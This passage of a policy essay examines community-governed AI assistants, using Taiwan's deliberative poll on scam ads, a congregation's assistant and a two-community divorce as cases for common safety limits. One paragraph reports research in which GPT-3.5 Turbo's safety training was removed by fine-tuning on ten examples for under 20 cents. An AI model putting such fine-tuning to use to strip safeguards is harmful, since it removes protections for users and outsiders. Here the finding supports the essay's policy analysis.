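|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms that misuse AI should pay large fines | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| AI systems that break the standards should stop until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

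About 85 per cent backed each of several proposals, but the published results include no vote on them as a package and no question about verifying advertisers. More than 70 per cent must have agreed both that platforms should bear primary responsibility and that the government should, so they had not settled which should have it. Discussion usually lowered support a little, and in the last case a lot. The ministry interprets the drop as a sign of caution. That is a reasonable result for an afternoon's deliberation, but it is hard to see it as growing agreement.

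The lottery also had limits. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) records 1,760 valid responses to the 200,000 messages, a response rate of less than 1 per cent. The organisers matched participants to the population by age, sex and region. But by the ministry's figures, about 88 per cent of participants had been to college, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for about half. Few participants were older people with little schooling, who may be easy targets for fake investment advisers.

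The 94 per cent is also a government figure. The ministry credited the fall to stricter regulation, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). In 2023, before the assembly met, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. It extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024. Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote that the company would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. They calculated that the fines could exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

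Officials also had other tools. The ministry said that AI scanning had cut fake celebrity advertisements from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000 (Taipei Times, 2025). This scanning looks much like the smarter filter that Tang rules out. Meta's tests suggest that verification alone reduced scam advertisements by at most 29 per cent in the places that required it. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* reports that losses from online scams halved in the first year of a wider government campaign, which also used AI to detect suspicious bank accounts.

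Scam advertising in Taiwan probably fell a long way, but the law, the fines and the scanning explain this better than the assembly does. The Ministry of Digital Affairs claims only that participants' opinions correspond to an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently drafted. The assembly may have made the bill easier to defend in public.

A sample of the whole country advised the national government on rules for everybody, so this wasn't communal self-rule either. It is better evidence about how a state might write common rules than about what happens when a congregation writes its own.

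### Who speaks for the community?

Civic AI describes churches, unions, neighbourhood associations and local governments as "the primary actors in care" and proposes that kami support them. This respects institutions that people already trust. But a bishop, a parish council and a women's group in the same diocese may disagree about divorce. If the developer takes its instructions from the bishop, he gains influence over the private advice his parishioners receive, which they never agreed to give him, much as the sultan's letter strengthened a patriarch against his own flock. Recognition would also give groups a reason to claim to be communities, as it did in the last century of the empire.

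A developer could ask the members instead. Choosing them by lottery would give a shy parishioner the same chance of a seat as a churchwarden. Tang also describes an online trial in which people told AI agents their views and red lines, and hundreds of these agents deliberated. Someone afraid to contradict her bishop in person might do it through an agent. In the trial, 85 per cent of the agents converged on democratic processes when asked whether AI should follow fixed values or a process. This is weak evidence about the public, though, because Tang does not explain how people joined, and those who try a deliberation platform probably like democratic processes already.

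A congregation that believes God gave authority to its elders may regard a lottery as an attack on its faith. A developer that insists on a lottery anyway imposes a common rule about how communities govern themselves, but if it doesn't insist, it sides with the elders. Leaving the choice to the community does not settle the matter, because the dispute is about who may make that choice.

### Members who disagree

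Suppose Miriam, who is nineteen, asks her congregation's assistant whether she may marry outside the faith. The congregation can fairly expect the assistant to explain its teaching. The harder questions are whether the assistant may mention that other believers disagree, whether it must tell her that the law lets her marry whom she likes, and whether her elders can read the conversation.

Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to keep learning from approval and disapproval, as a newcomer to a village would. That could help Miriam if her disapproval counts as much as anyone's, but elders tend to express disapproval more confidently than nineteen-year-olds. Tang is more concerned with people in Miriam's position and wants anyone a system harms to be able to contest the outcome and "force repair".

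Tang and Green want communities to write their own tests, so that a developer can check each new version of a model for harms that people have reported before. They also suggest letting people report harm under partial anonymity. A digital signature could prove that the person lives in a certain country and is between 18 and 50, without revealing their name. Partial anonymity would protect Miriam well in a large city, but in a congregation of sixty the complaint itself could identify her.

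Miriam would have one advantage over an Ottoman Christian, who had to belong to exactly one community. Tang and Green imagine many kami with overlapping responsibilities, so she could put the same question to the assistant at her clinic, her union or the public library. That is an improvement as long as her family doesn't control her phone.

### Can a user leave?

Tang and Green compare leaving an AI provider to changing phone companies, where customers can keep their numbers because regulators made the companies allow it. A provider whose users can't leave has little reason to listen to them. Civic AI also cites a Utah law requiring social networks to let users take their connections to a rival, and suggests that governments buy only AI systems that work with other systems.

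These measures mainly protect a community from its supplier. Civic AI's chief test for a kami is whether it can shut down "without trapping the community inside it", and the paper recommends practising the handover twice a year. But Miriam may need protection from the community itself. She can download her conversations, but if the congregation's assistant also arranges its school places, loans and jobs, she may lose all of those by leaving. Taking one question elsewhere is much easier than leaving for good, as it was under the Ottomans, and a portable chat history does little to change that.

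Developers could keep essential services separate from community membership. A clinic that uses a congregation's assistant could also accept bookings from any other assistant, so a patient who changes her religion can keep her doctor.

### Two assistants and one divorce

Self-rule gets harder when a dispute involves two communities. Suppose Hana and Paul are divorcing. They have a house worth €300,000 in Paul's name and €60,000 in savings in Hana's. Paul put €100,000 into the house from money he had before the marriage. In Hana's community, spouses own everything jointly. In Paul's, each spouse keeps whatever is in their own name.

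Hana and Paul each consult an assistant that follows their own community's rules. Hana's tells her to expect €180,000 and Paul's tells him to expect €300,000, a total of €480,000, but the couple have only €360,000. Both assistants have applied their rules correctly, and each spouse will now take the other's honest offer as an insult.

Somebody has to decide which rules apply. They could be the rules of whichever spouse files for divorce, or a neutral default, here a state law that returns what each spouse brought into the marriage and splits the rest equally. The stronger party's rules might also prevail, perhaps because Paul's community is larger and the local court has adopted its assistant.

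| Rules that apply | Hana gets | Paul gets |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's, if Hana files | €180,000 | €180,000 |
| The claimant's, if Paul files | €60,000 | €300,000 |
| A neutral default | €130,000 | €230,000 |
| The stronger party's (Paul's) | €60,000 | €300,000 |

If the claimant's rules apply, €120,000 depends on who files first. This gives each spouse a reason to file quickly, even if the couple might otherwise have tried counselling. Either spouse could also join a community with more favourable rules beforehand, as some unhappy spouses in Lebanon do.

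The stronger party's rules are at least predictable. But Hana would gain nothing by going to court, since the €60,000 is already in her account. Others in her community might stay away because they expected a biased hearing, as some Ottoman Christians may have done, so a low number of complaints would be poor evidence that they were content.

The default gives both spouses less than their own assistants told them they would get. Returning Paul's €100,000 reflects his community's idea of property and halving the rest reflects Hana's, so the default isn't neutral in any deep sense. A legislature had to choose that combination, and voters may want a different one. But neither spouse can choose the rule to suit the case, and both can learn it in advance.

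The default would work best as a fallback. Each assistant could explain its community's teaching and then state what a court would award if the couple failed to agree. Hana's assistant would tell her that her community thinks she deserves €180,000 and that a court would give her €130,000. The couple could still agree to joint ownership, but they would be bargaining from the same figures.

Property is the easier half of the case. Suppose Hana's community recognises a divorce only if the husband consents. A court can legally end her marriage without Paul's consent, but she can't remarry in her community until he agrees, and he might demand €50,000 to do so. A default rule about property would not prevent that. Her assistant could at least warn her before she signs, although a community that dislikes divorce may have told it not to.

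Civic AI proposes that neighbouring systems sign treaties with procedures for disputes and appeals, and pass cases that neither can handle to a wider body. This would provide a forum for disputes between the two sides, which the Two Row Wampum lacked. The treaty would still have to specify which rules the forum applies to Hana's savings and Paul's house.

### Limits that no community may waive

The main safety objection to letting communities write their own AI rules is that some rules could harm outsiders. A congregation's rules about marriage mostly affect its own members and the people they marry, but a group that told its assistant to help make a nerve agent would endanger everyone, including neighbours who never accepted the risk. If nineteen communities forbid such help and a twentieth allows it, the first nineteen are hardly any safer.

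Smaller harms can also move elsewhere. When Taiwan's rules blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's systems showed the advertisements more often to people in other countries, according to the internal documents in the Carrier Management report. Meta's staff noted that the harm would move with the advertisements. Leibo and colleagues recognise a similar problem with AI safety in general, since anyone can benefit from other people's precautions without taking on the burden of their own.

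Some AI safety researchers also doubt that modest systems would survive. A group that ignored the caps on computing power could build a more capable assistant, and members of neighbouring groups might switch to it. Civic AI proposes that outside bodies verify compliance with the caps and that no system run without proof of it. Enforcing this would require a common authority with the power to switch off any system in the federation, even though the design is meant to avoid a single ruler.

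Defenders of community rules can reply that a few firm common rules would be enough. In *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, the Institute for Ethics in AI presents its approach as an addition to existing alignment methods, which it calls indispensable for technical safeguards. A short list might forbid any help with mass killing or with breaking into other people's computers. It might also require an assistant to say whose rules it is following, and to tell any user what the law allows and where to get help if they are in danger. The Catholic school and Hana's community could each keep their teaching on marriage under such a list.

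Almost every community could accept the two bans, which protect outsiders. The two duties to inform would meet more resistance because they protect members from their own leaders. A strict sect may say that an assistant undermines its way of life by telling a frightened wife about a women's refuge. That may be true, but without the rule, the whole burden of preserving that way of life falls on the wife.

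Keeping the common rules firm is partly a technical problem. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safety training, so a parish that fine-tuned a model to teach its catechism might unintentionally make it less likely to follow the common rules.

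A developer that runs the model on its own computers can screen the training examples and check the answers, but it can't do this when a community has its own copy. Tang prefers local control. She described using a kami on a plane with no internet connection, running on hardware that she and a collaborator "hold, inspect and can shut down". Having its own copy frees a community from its supplier but makes the common rules much harder to enforce.

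Developers currently write many of the common rules through training and terms of use. They can act within hours of discovering a danger, but communities can't vote them out. If a developer withdraws a model, a community that relied on it has to adapt and test another. A state can debate its rules in public and punish companies that ignore them. Meta had decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, and Taiwan made it do so by threatening fines larger than Meta's profits there. But a state can also treat political criticism as a danger, as China does in its rules for generative AI.

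Whoever writes the list therefore needs a test for what belongs on it. One possible test is whether the conduct seriously harms people who had no say in the community's rules or no practical way to leave. By that test, helping to make a nerve agent and hiding the law from a frightened wife belong on the list, but criticising a president does not. The pupil who asks her school's assistant about contraception is a harder case, because she did not choose the school, and her parents may have chosen it for its rule on the subject.
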